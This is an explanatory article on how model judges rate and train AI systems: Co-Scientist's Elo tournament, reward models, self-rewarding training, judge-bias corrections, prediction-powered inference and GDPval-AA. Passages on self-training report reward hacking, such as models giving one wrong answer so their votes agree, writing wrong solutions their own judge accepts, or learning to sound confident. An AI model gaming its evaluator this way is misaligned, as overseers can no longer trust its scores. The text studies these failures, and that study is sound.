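On 22 November 2026, the first-place model on Arena led second place by 7 points and tenth place by 26. A judge with an average error of 54 points would do little better than chance at choosing between the top two. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's tables, lists the 30th-place model at 1,482 points. If a judge underrated the leader by 54 points and scored every other model correctly, the leader would fall to 1,473 and drop out of the top 30.

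The table somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the order of models with similar scores, because they share some of the error. If a judge overrates all strong models by 40 points, the order among them doesn't change. But an affinity bias affects only some of the top models, and chance affects each one differently. The order of the top models is uncertain even in the human votes.

For a developer who wants to know roughly where a new model stands, 54 points may be close enough. A model the judge rates at 1,300 is very unlikely to be one of the leaders, and the estimate takes a few thousand judge calls instead of weeks of public voting.

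## Systems that rank and improve their own outputs

If a leaderboard's judge makes a mistake, a model is ranked wrongly, but its answers don't change. Some systems also use the judge's verdicts to decide what to write next, or to train the model that writes it, so the judge's preferences shape the answers as well as the ratings.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a system that proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them by Elo rating. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe how it works. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and several "agents" then work on it. All of them run on the same model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. They repeat four steps:

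1. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, and another reviews them and discards the flawed ones.
2. Each remaining hypothesis enters a tournament with a rating of 1200. A ranking agent compares two at a time and decides which is better. For the top-ranked hypotheses it first simulates a debate between scientists, and for the others it makes a quicker comparison.
3. Another agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leading ones. The old ones stay in the pool unchanged, and the new ones have to compete with them.
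4. A last agent summarises the points that keep coming up in reviews and debates. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

Nothing in this loop trains the model. Only the prompts and the pool of hypotheses change.

The summary goes to the reviewers as well as the writers. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for a drug against the nerve disease ALS. If reviewers notice in nine out of ten reviews that a proposed drug may not be able to enter the brain, the summary ensures that all later reviews check for this problem. This should improve the reviews, but it also changes the standard during the tournament, so a hypothesis that competes for a long time is rated on verdicts reached under different instructions. The researchers say that the writing agent uses the feedback selectively to avoid fitting its hypotheses too closely to the criticisms.

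### Are higher-rated answers more often correct?

The researchers tested the ratings on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions used in the previous section. They entered each question as a research goal, let the tournament rate the system's answers, and only then compared the answers with the key. When they grouped the answers into bands of 50 Elo points, the higher bands tended to contain more correct answers. The top-rated answer was correct on 78.4 percent of the questions.

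Each question had its own tournament, so a rating of 1400 on an easy question doesn't mean the same as 1400 on a hard one. A high band might contain more answers to easy questions. To check for this, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times without the tournament, and compared its average accuracy on the questions in each band.

The result agrees with what Remeli and Hardt found for other model judges. However, the 78.4 percent is the score of the whole system, which searches the web and makes many attempts at each question, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. A useful comparison would be to choose the most common of the 32 plain answers, which would also produce one answer per question without an answer key.

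Exam questions also have answers that experts already know, so the model may have learned much of what it needs to recognise a correct one. With a new hypothesis, nobody yet knows whether it is true.

### What a rising rating shows

Gottweis and colleagues also tracked the ratings across 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine. They divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten equal groups, from earliest to most recent. Both the best rating in a group and the average of its ten best rose over time. They interpret this as an improvement in quality, but point out that the ratings come from the system itself, not from an independent standard.

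Under Elo's standard update, the winner gains as many points as its opponent loses, and each new hypothesis starts at 1200. The average rating of the whole pool therefore stays at 1200, however good or bad the hypotheses are. Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so rising ratings can show at most that the judge prefers later hypotheses to earlier ones.

A rising top rating may not show that a system's ideas are getting better. Suppose all the ideas in a pool are equally good and the judge picks every winner by coin flip. The ratings still spread out, because some ideas win more often by chance. The higher an idea's rating, the less it gains from a win and the more it loses from a defeat, which limits the spread. With a K-factor of 32, the ratings settle at a standard deviation of about 55 points. On average, the best of 10 ideas then has a rating of about 1285, and the best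 of 100 has about 1340. A system that reported only its best rating would appear to improve by about 55 points as it went from 10 ideas to 100, even though all the ideas were equally good.

Dividing the hypotheses into equal groups removes this effect, because each group has the same number of chances to produce a lucky winner. The number of matches can still affect the best rating. In the coin-flip example, the best of ten new ideas has a rating of about 1250 after five matches and about 1280 after 30. Co-Scientist gives more matches to new and high-rated hypotheses, but the latest ones have the least time to compete. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a steady rise over 203 goals, and the judge probably did prefer the later hypotheses.

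Suppose hypotheses are repeatedly criticised in debates for not discussing whether a drug can enter the brain. Only one in ten of the early hypotheses discusses this, but nine in ten of the new ones do once the criticism is in the agents' prompts. If only one of two hypotheses discusses the point, the judge prefers that one 75 percent of the time. If both or neither do, it picks at random. A new hypothesis then beats an old one 70 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points.

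The new hypotheses are better than the old ones if they propose drugs that can enter the brain, but not if they propose the same drugs and add a sentence saying that this will be checked. The judge could reach the same verdicts in both cases, producing the same 147 points, so an output can be fitted to a judge without being better by any other standard.

### Experts as competitors and as judges

Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals in their own fields, each with a best guess at the solution. Gottweis and colleagues entered these guesses in the tournament, together with Co-Scientist's hypotheses and answers from five other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. As Co-Scientist spent more time on the goals, its best hypotheses overtook both the experts and the other models in the ratings. Co-Scientist also revised the experts' guesses, and the revised versions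 eventually rated higher than the hypotheses it had developed alone.

The model that judged these comparisons had also written Co-Scientist's hypotheses, so self-preference may have helped them. The comparison also set the best of many hypotheses against a single guess. In the coin-flip example, the top-rated of ten equally good ideas leads the average idea by about 85 points. The researchers acknowledge that their rating may favour features that have little to do with accuracy or with what scientists want, and they call the result on revised guesses preliminary.

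For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts also ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist, o1 and two Gemini models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and the experts gave it the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

However, an average rank of 2.36 is only slightly better than chance. If the experts had ranked the four outputs at random, each system would have averaged about 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals. The experts' rankings are therefore compatible with a modest advantage for Co-Scientist or with none. Three of four model judges also preferred its outputs, but the researchers say that both tests are too small for reliable conclusions.

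In a larger evaluation, six cancer specialists read 78 of the system's proposals for using existing drugs against cancer and mostly gave them high marks. Another specialist had already removed the implausible ones, which the researchers note may have raised the marks. The specialists didn't compare proposals with high and low Elo ratings, so the evaluation didn't test the ranking.

### Laboratory tests

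Experimental results don't depend on the preferences of Gemini or any other judge. Gottweis and colleagues report three sets of tests on cells or miniature organs grown from human cells. In each, experts chose what to test from the system's leading suggestions.

| Test | Chosen from | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier evidence | 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 drugs | 3 |
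| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 drugs | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis | 15 top-ranked hypotheses | 3 targets | 2 |

The most interesting success is KIRA6, a compound with no previous laboratory or clinical evidence against acute myeloid leukaemia. It inhibited three leukaemia cell lines, one of them at a very low concentration. The liver test involved three targets, which are proteins that affect how genes are switched on and off. Drugs acting on two of them reduced scarring without poisoning the cells.

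These results show that the system can produce ideas that survive a first experiment, but not that higher-rated ideas are more likely to succeed, because nobody tested the low-rated ideas for comparison. The experts' choices may also explain some of the successes. The samples are tiny too, and one success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 percent. The researchers describe the leukaemia experiments as a first check and warn that a drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients.

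A fourth test comes closer to checking the ranking. Microbiologists had discovered how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the result. They gave Co-Scientist a page of background and two earlier papers, and asked for an explanation. Its top-ranked suggestion in the tournament was the one they had confirmed in the laboratory, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. The tournament's judge could not have read this answer in the published literature. But this is a single case, and the scientists chose the question knowing that it had a good answer.

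*Nature* published a later version of the research on 19 May 2026. Google DeepMind's announcement from the same day, *Co-Scientist* (2026), describes a system that has the same six specialised agents and still relies on an Elo tournament. According to the announcement, the system uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses against literature and data, and it can consult databases of chemicals and proteins. This adds evidence that the model didn't write, although the model still interprets it. The announcement includes no new test of whether higher-rated hypotheses are more often true. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that the liver study has appeared separately in the journal *Advanced Science*.

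*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) contrasts Co-Scientist, whose hypotheses need experiments afterwards, with systems that get external test results in every cycle. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes algorithms, runs each program and measures the result. Latent-Y designs antibodies and has a laboratory test them before it designs the next ones. In these systems, a rising score means the programs or antibodies did better on the test. A persuasive description doesn't raise the score, though the score can still mislead if the test measures the wrong thing.

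### How scientists and model judges rate new ideas

Co-Scientist's experts judged only a few dozen outputs. A much larger survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), shows how far model judges' verdicts can differ from scientists'. The researchers took the research question from each of 121,640 preprints and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the preprint authors' own. They then asked the preprint authors to rate five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, on scales from 1 to 9. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

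Three model judges rated the same hypotheses using the same instructions. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any scale. The scientists were often harsh on weak ideas, while the models gave almost everything a score somewhat above the middle. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

When the models compared two hypotheses directly, as in a tournament, they agreed with the scientist's preference in 53 to 61 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Their choices also changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

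In a separate test, two model judges rated machine-written hypotheses and the authors' own for 5,000 research questions. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the machine-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The two kinds scored about the same on feasibility and probability.

The survey doesn't show how much of this gap is undeserved, because the scientists rated only the machine-written hypotheses. Some of it may be deserved, since human reviewers in a 2024 experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto also found model-written research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. But a gap of 2.3 points on a nine-point scale would be a large advantage in a tournament that rewards novelty. Gemini 2.5 Flash is closely related to the model that judged Co-Scientist's hypotheses against the experts' guesses. Bao and colleagues did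 not test Co-Scientist itself, and the models in their survey had only one attempt at each question. The scientists also knew that a machine had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings.

Even a weak judge can help find better ideas, but its scores exaggerate the gain. Suppose that a judge's ratings and experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.35 and both follow a normal distribution. The idea the judge rates highest out of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the judge's scale, but only about 0.9 above average on the experts' scale, or about a third as much. This fits an observation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, that systems evaluating their own research tend to rate its quality higher than human reviewers do.

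A tournament also depends on the variety of ideas that enter it. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that criticism and re-ranking only reorder what the underlying model already tends to produce. They had 12 models from four developers propose follow-up hypotheses for about 100 papers. By their measure, ten hypotheses from the same model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science and 2.6 in biology, while ten from different models amounted to only 3.6 and 3.1.

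The argument applies only partly to Co-Scientist, which also reads new literature and writes new hypotheses from old ones. But the same model does both, so a high rating might mean only that a hypothesis is the best version of an idea the model would have produced anyway.

### From pairwise verdicts to a reward model

Co-Scientist's underlying model retains nothing from a run except what the system stores for it. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that later versions could learn from the tournament results through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. Developers have trained chatbots on pairwise verdicts in this way for years, using the same formula as Elo ratings.

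A Bradley–Terry fit gives a strength to each contestant on a fixed list, but a model in training keeps writing new answers that are not on the list. Developers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number r. This number replaces the strength s in the Bradley–Terry formula.

As with ratings, the fit uses maximum likelihood. For a single verdict, this means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the winner would win:

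loss = −ln P(winner beats loser) = ln(1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser)))

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points lower. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the model's predicted probability that the winner would be preferred. A surprising verdict therefore has a larger effect than an expected one, as in Elo's update.

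Bao and colleagues trained a reward model like this on the scientists' preferences, with an extra term for how far apart the scientist had rated the two hypotheses. On new pairs from biology, it predicted which hypothesis the scientist found more novel 69 percent of the time. The best ready-made reward model they tested was right about 50 percent of the time. For comparison, they calculated that reviewers at academic conferences agree on which of two papers is better 61 percent of the time, although judging papers is a different task. A reward model can evidently learn something about scientists' taste, but only because scientists provide the judgments it is trained on.

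Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the language model to write answers that it scores highly. The training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from.

A judge's bias does more harm in these systems than on a leaderboard. A strength estimated from one judge's verdicts combines an answer's quality with the judge's bias towards it. The reward model learns this combined score, and training increases whichever part is easier to increase. If a confident tone raises the score as much as correcting an error, a model that can't find the error can still learn to sound confident.

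### A model that judges its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University had a model based on Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score its own answers out of five against written criteria. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one. They trained the model on these pairs and then had the new version write and score the next set.

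They didn't need a separate reward model, because they used a method called direct preference optimization. It keeps the loss above but calculates r from the language model itself:

r = β × ln(probability of the answer under the current model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Reducing the loss makes the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one.

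After two rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, so the improvement didn't appear only in the model's own scores. But the answers had also more than doubled in length, and AlpacaEval's judge is known to favour long answers, so it is hard to say how much their quality improved.

Mathematics problems allow a stricter test because they have answer keys. Researchers have tried even simpler rewards on these problems. The model might be rewarded whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often over many attempts, or whenever it is confident. At first sight this shouldn't teach the model anything, since no information comes from outside.

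Rewarding a model for giving its own majority answer can help at first. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times. On 70 of them, it is right 60 percent of the time. On the other 30, it is right 30 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is 51 percent. The reward trains it to give its most common answer every time, which raises its accuracy to 70 percent.

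An answer key would confirm that the gain is real. However, anyone could have reached 70 percent before the training by asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer. On the remaining 30 questions, the model now always makes a mistake that it used to make often. The reward is already at its maximum, so it can't guide the model any further.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

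In practice, training often continues past that limit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards based on a model's own majority answer or confidence, and found that training on them eventually collapsed whatever settings the researchers chose. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade and didn't collapse within one pass through the training data.

Other rewards failed because of how they were calculated. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers it. A model rewarded for this probability became more confident and wrote very short answers. Averaging over the tokens removed the advantage of short answers but encouraged the model to pad its answers with repetitive text.

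*Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models after three such methods had collapsed. All three models had become substantially less accurate on four mathematics tests. The two methods that reward confidence also made the model worse at programming and general knowledge. Majority voting left those abilities about the same, probably because the model had learned a narrower trick. It put the same wrong answer in the space for the final result each time, which made the vote unanimous.

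*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes an even simpler case. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, by giving a single letter. Rewarded for agreeing with itself, it mostly ended up giving the same letter for every question. This earns full marks for agreement but gets only about 10 percent of the questions right if the correct letters are spread evenly.

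A standard remedy is a bonus for trying different answers, but the researchers found that it has to be in place early. With majority voting, a bonus large enough to keep a model from collapsing didn't rescue one that had already collapsed, because a model that gives only one answer has no alternatives to reward.

Written judgements can fail too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model solved problems and was rewarded based on its own answers to questions about its solutions. Training greatly improved accuracy at first. When the researchers continued far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it accepted as right.

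Surprisingly little outside information was enough to prevent this. Training remained stable when the judge saw the correct answer for 10 percent of the prompts, and also when it saw the answer for only 1 percent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained a model to predict how computer environments respond to an agent's actions, uses a similar safeguard. Part of its reward comes from fixed rules that a judge's biases can't affect.

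Developers can also avoid the collapse by stopping training in time, but they can only tell when to stop by measuring accuracy on problems with known answers. Stopping also leaves the model just as able to mislead its judge if training resumes.

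## Bringing in evidence from outside: anchors, panels and human labels

In the self-training experiments, correct answers for a few prompts prevented collapse because they contained information missing from the model's own verdicts. A ranking by a model judge needs outside information for the same reason. Some common remedies supply it, but others only add an assumption or more verdicts of the same kind.

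### Extra terms for style and family

An analyst can add terms for suspected biases to the Bradley–Terry fit at almost no cost. When judge r compares A with B,

log-odds that r prefers A to B = (q_A − q_B) + c × (x_A − x_B) + f × (k_A,r − k_B,r) ± κ

Here q is quality, x is a feature of style such as length, and k is 1 if the contestant belongs to the judge's family and 0 otherwise. The position term κ is positive when A comes first and negative when B does. The analyst estimates q, c, f and κ together, then ranks the contestants by q alone.

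An analyst can estimate the effect of position from the verdicts, but can estimate the effect of length only when the contestants are models rather than single texts, because a model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. The analyst has to assume that a model's longer answers are no better, relative to its opponents' answers, than its shorter ones. If a model writes more when it has more to say, the fit will count part of the resulting advantage as length bias.

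A model's family never changes, so estimating f requires judges from at least two families. Suppose model A comes from the same company as judge 1, and model B from the same company as judge 2. Judge 1 prefers A 60 percent of the time, and judge 2 splits evenly. If both judges favour their own families equally, A is truly better by 35 Elo points. If only judge 1 is biased, A and B are equally good. A third judge from an unrelated company can show which explanation is right, provided that it is neutral between A and B. The family term therefore depends on the assumption that judges favour no family except their own. The term can remove that favouritism, but any preference that all the judges share remains in q.

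Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested when correcting for style helps. They corrected for elaboration rather than raw length, because GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers but penalised obvious filler. The correction helped only when the correlation between elaboration and true quality was below a threshold of between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. For five cheap judges that were competent but biased, it added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the five best answers found. It made no difference for the strongest models, and for an unbiased simulated judge it lowered the share from 86 to 79 percent.

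The researchers recommend testing the correction on a few answers of known quality before using it. With ten or more such answers, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, although their sample can't rule out an error rate of up to 6 percent. The outside evidence comes from these answers, and the correction only applies it.

### Keeping judges away from their relatives

Discarding every verdict a judge gives on its own answers removes self-preference without having to estimate it. Removing family bias as well would require excluding whole families.

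Excluding judges from the same company as a contestant can leave few judges for the most important comparisons. Suppose a panel consists of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model. When a Claude model is compared with a GPT model, only the Gemini judge remains, and any bias it has toward either one directly affects the ratings. All three judges are available when both contestants come from other companies. If one judge is less consistent than the others, the rating gaps shrink for the pairs it decides alone. Exclusion also doesn't correct mistakes that the remaining judges share with a contestant from another company.

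### Panels of different models

Verga and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed a panel of three smaller models from different companies. In their tests, the panel matched human judgements better than a single large judge and cost about a seventh as much. The same year, the *Language Model Council* had 20 models write tests on emotional dilemmas, answer them and judge one another's answers.

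Because a panel can't average out a preference that all its members share, its value depends on how independent their errors are. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because under this formula even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

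All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, so an operator who took a unanimous verdict as proof would have accepted 51 wrong verdicts. If the judges' errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In about half of the 51, the judges reported a contradiction that the human labels didn't support.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the median verdict of several juries with the most accurate single judge on seven sets of graded answers. No jury was clearly better than that judge on any set, even with more expensive models as judges.

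The comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because an operator can identify the most accurate judge only by checking the judges against human labels. Without labels, a panel at least protects a ranking from an unlucky choice of judge.

### Correcting model verdicts with human labels

People can label only a small sample, but that sample can show how far a model judge errs on average. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the error measured on the small sample to correct the judge's verdicts on a large one:

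estimate = judge's average on the large sample + (human average − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Suppose a model judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and prefers A on 62 percent of them. People compare the same models on 400 other prompts drawn at random from the same source. They prefer A on 55 percent of these, while the judge prefers A on 63 percent. The judge therefore overrates A by about 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54 percent. On the Elo scale, A's lead falls from 85 points to 28.

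The human labels alone would have given 55 percent. How much the 10,000 verdicts add depends on how often the judge and the people agree on individual prompts. Suppose they agree on 304 of the 400, or 76 percent, which is typical of the judges in the previous comparison with Arena votes when both sides picked a winner. The simple correction is then barely more precise than the human labels alone, because random disagreement adds almost as much noise as the extra verdicts remove.

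A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they agree poorly with people. In this example, the best weight is about one half, which gives an estimate of 54.5 percent with a margin of ±4.2 points. With human labels alone, the margin is ±4.9 points. The 10,000 verdicts therefore narrow the margin about as much as 140 additional human labels would.

The same approach can correct a whole ranking. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to calculate a set of possible positions for each model, with a guarantee about how often the sets contain the true positions. Most such methods assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier results. Many leaderboards break this assumption by showing closely matched models to voters more often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to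 such cases, with margins of error that remain valid even if preferences don't follow the assumed rating formula.

Rankings can remain uncertain when only a small share of the data has correct labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), PPI used correct labels for 5 percent of the data. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking on GPQA, a set of science questions, but the interval around that figure ran from 0.45 to 0.89. Its margins of error were more dependable, including the true value about 89 percent of the time on GPQA and 95 percent on MMLU-Pro.

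Of the remedies so far, PPI addresses circularity most fully, because it measures the judge's total error instead of modelling particular biases. It corrects self-preference, affinity bias and shared blind spots, even if nobody has identified them. But each model needs its own human labels, since a judge may overrate one model and underrate another. Kargi and Salinas avoid this expense by using human votes on other models, but they have to assume that the new model resembles the old ones. Any error in the human labels remains, whatever method the analyst chooses.

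### Why the saving is limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels such a correction can save. In their set-up, each of a model's answers is either right or wrong, and the judge marks each one as right or wrong. Experts check a random sample of n answers. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make the n labels worth more than

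n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many answers the judge marks. PPI with the best weight is the most precise method possible under these conditions.

Their main theorem is that if a judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it assesses, then ρ² is at most one half. The n labels are then worth at most 2n, so the judge can save at most half of the labelling.

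To see why, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes ten mistakes in marking them. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers, so its ten mistakes are right answers that it marked as wrong. It has then rejected 20 answers, only half of which are wrong. The rejections narrow down where the errors are, but an expert still has to find out how many there are. In this case, 100 expert labels combined with the judge's marks give as precise an estimate as 180 expert labels alone.

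If the judge catches only five of the wrong answers, it has missed five and must have rejected five right ones. Half of its rejections are again mistaken, and 100 labels are now worth only 125. A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model can never reject more wrong answers than right ones.

The limit is looser for better judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, labels can be worth up to four times as much, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20 times. The theorem is most restrictive for new models that may be better than any available judge, and people most want ratings for those models. A judge can be more accurate than the model, and so save more labels, where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

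A judge that often agrees with the truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and a judge approves 90 percent of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82 percent of the time, and its approval rate equals the model's accuracy. But its marks contain no information about which answers are right, so an analyst who doesn't know that the two rates match needs as many human labels as they would without the judge.

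The theorem is harder to apply to pairwise rankings. There, the verdict of a person or an expert serves as the truth, and the model's win rate serves as its accuracy. A middling model wins about half of its comparisons, but most judges agree with people more than half the time, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. The formula with ρ still applies. If two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, 100 human labels are worth 100 / (4a(1 − a)), where a is the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with people. The table gives examples, ignoring ties.

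| Judge agrees with people on | 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 104 |
| 66% | 111 |
| 76% | 137 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 95% | 526 |

Experiments gave similar results. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85 percent of the time, but Dorner and colleagues found that adding its judgments never quite doubled the value of the human labels for any of the six models evaluated. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped a little, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

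Analysts can do better only by adding information or assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false approvals into the estimate and fits it by constrained maximum likelihood. Constraints on those rates can make the estimate more precise, but constraints that are wrong for a new model will make its estimate wrong too.

### GDPval and its human judges

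GDPval is a test of professional work that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation, come from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees a task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and ranks them. The result is a win, loss or tie against a person, so a model's score doesn't depend on which other models took part.

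Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in OpenAI's first study. Experts judged its work as good as or better than the professionals' on about 47 to 48 percent of the public tasks, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a systems-analysis.ru reference page on the later version.

The same source reports that OpenAI's experimental automated grader agreed with human experts about 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71 percent of the time. By the calculation in the table, verdicts that agree with people on 66 percent of pairs would add only about 11 percent to the value of the human labels, even though the grader's agreement rate is close to the experts' own.

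### From one Gemini judge to a panel

Expert grading is too slow and expensive for ranking every new model, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, built GDPval-AA. It uses the 220 public tasks but replaces the experts with model judges. It also compares models with one another and calculates Elo ratings.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was initially the only judge, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a report from early 2026. GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399 and GLM-4.7 with 1185. None of these is a Google model, so self-preference was not strong enough to put Gemini first, though it could still have raised Gemini's rating. According to systems-analysis.ru, Artificial Analysis reported testing the judge for self-preference.

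In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a second version, which used a rotating panel of leading models as judges and shifted the scale so that human performance was 1000. Claude Fable 5 led the new table with 1818, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 1638 and GPT-5.5 with 1531.

Most of the change in the scores came from the new zero point. Earlier that month, Artificial Analysis had rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. Both scores fell by about 240 to 250 points, but the gap between them shrank only from 121 to 107.

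Comparing models with human experts made the ratings easier to interpret, but also more surprising. Under the Elo formula, Claude Opus 4.8's lead of 638 points over the experts means that judges should prefer its work about 97.5 percent of the time. Nine months earlier, in the original GDPval, the best model had only roughly matched the experts. Models had improved a great deal in that time, but the two figures also come from different judges. If model judges value the formatting or thoroughness of model-written documents more than experts do, they will rate human work lower than experts would. Because the human rating is fixed at 1000, this error appears as a higher rating for every model rather than a lower one for humans.

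### A frozen model as the anchor

Version 2.1 no longer anchors the scale to human work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the anchor is now DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum setting, rated 1600. A model above 1600 has done better than this DeepSeek model in the judges' opinion, but its rating no longer shows whether its work is better than a professional's.

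Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* also lists an October release called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 with a rating of 1746. If that release had replaced the anchor under the same name and kept the rating of 1600, every other model would have appeared to lose 146 points.

The new version also changed the fit to Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, the judge reports the true preference with probability η and the opposite one otherwise:

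P(judge prefers A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

If η is 0.9 and the judge prefers A on 75 percent of prompts, A's true win rate is about 81 percent, and its lead grows from 191 points to 255. The fit corrects for random mistakes, which pull ratings together. It doesn't correct for a consistent bias, because it assumes the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. Artificial Analysis says the change shifted the scores but left the order largely the same.

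Results from two papers show how much the scale matters. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 1053 under its version of the second protocol, which would put the model slightly above human experts. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rated the same model at 879 on version 2.1. Both teams then trained it on synthetic work tasks, and its rating rose to 1352 in *WorkGenesis* and 1565 in *WorkFactory*. The 213-point gap between the trained models can't show which method was better, because the starting ratings already differed by 174 points in the opposite direction.

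The current panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The system draws one of them for each comparison, rather than having them vote together, and hides which model produced which work. Tasks with audio or video still have a single judge, Gemini.

Drawing one judge for each comparison averages the judges' biases just as pooling their verdicts does. Suppose the Claude judge favours Claude models by 5.1 percentage points, the average bias that Awuni and colleagues found among older judges towards models from their own families. If it decides a third of the comparisons and the other judges are neutral, a Claude model gains 1.7 points on average, or about 12 Elo points. That is more than the nine-point lead Claude Opus 5.5 (1866 ± 26) held over Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857 ± 25) at the top of the version 2.1 table, although the order of the two is uncertain even without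 this bias.

### Mollick's objections

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, argued in April 2026 that GDPval-AA "tells us nothing" because one AI model, then Gemini 3.1, judges others' answers to public questions, according to gentic.news. After the June update, Mollick objected to the continued use of AI judges and said it was unclear how Artificial Analysis had established the human rating, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026).

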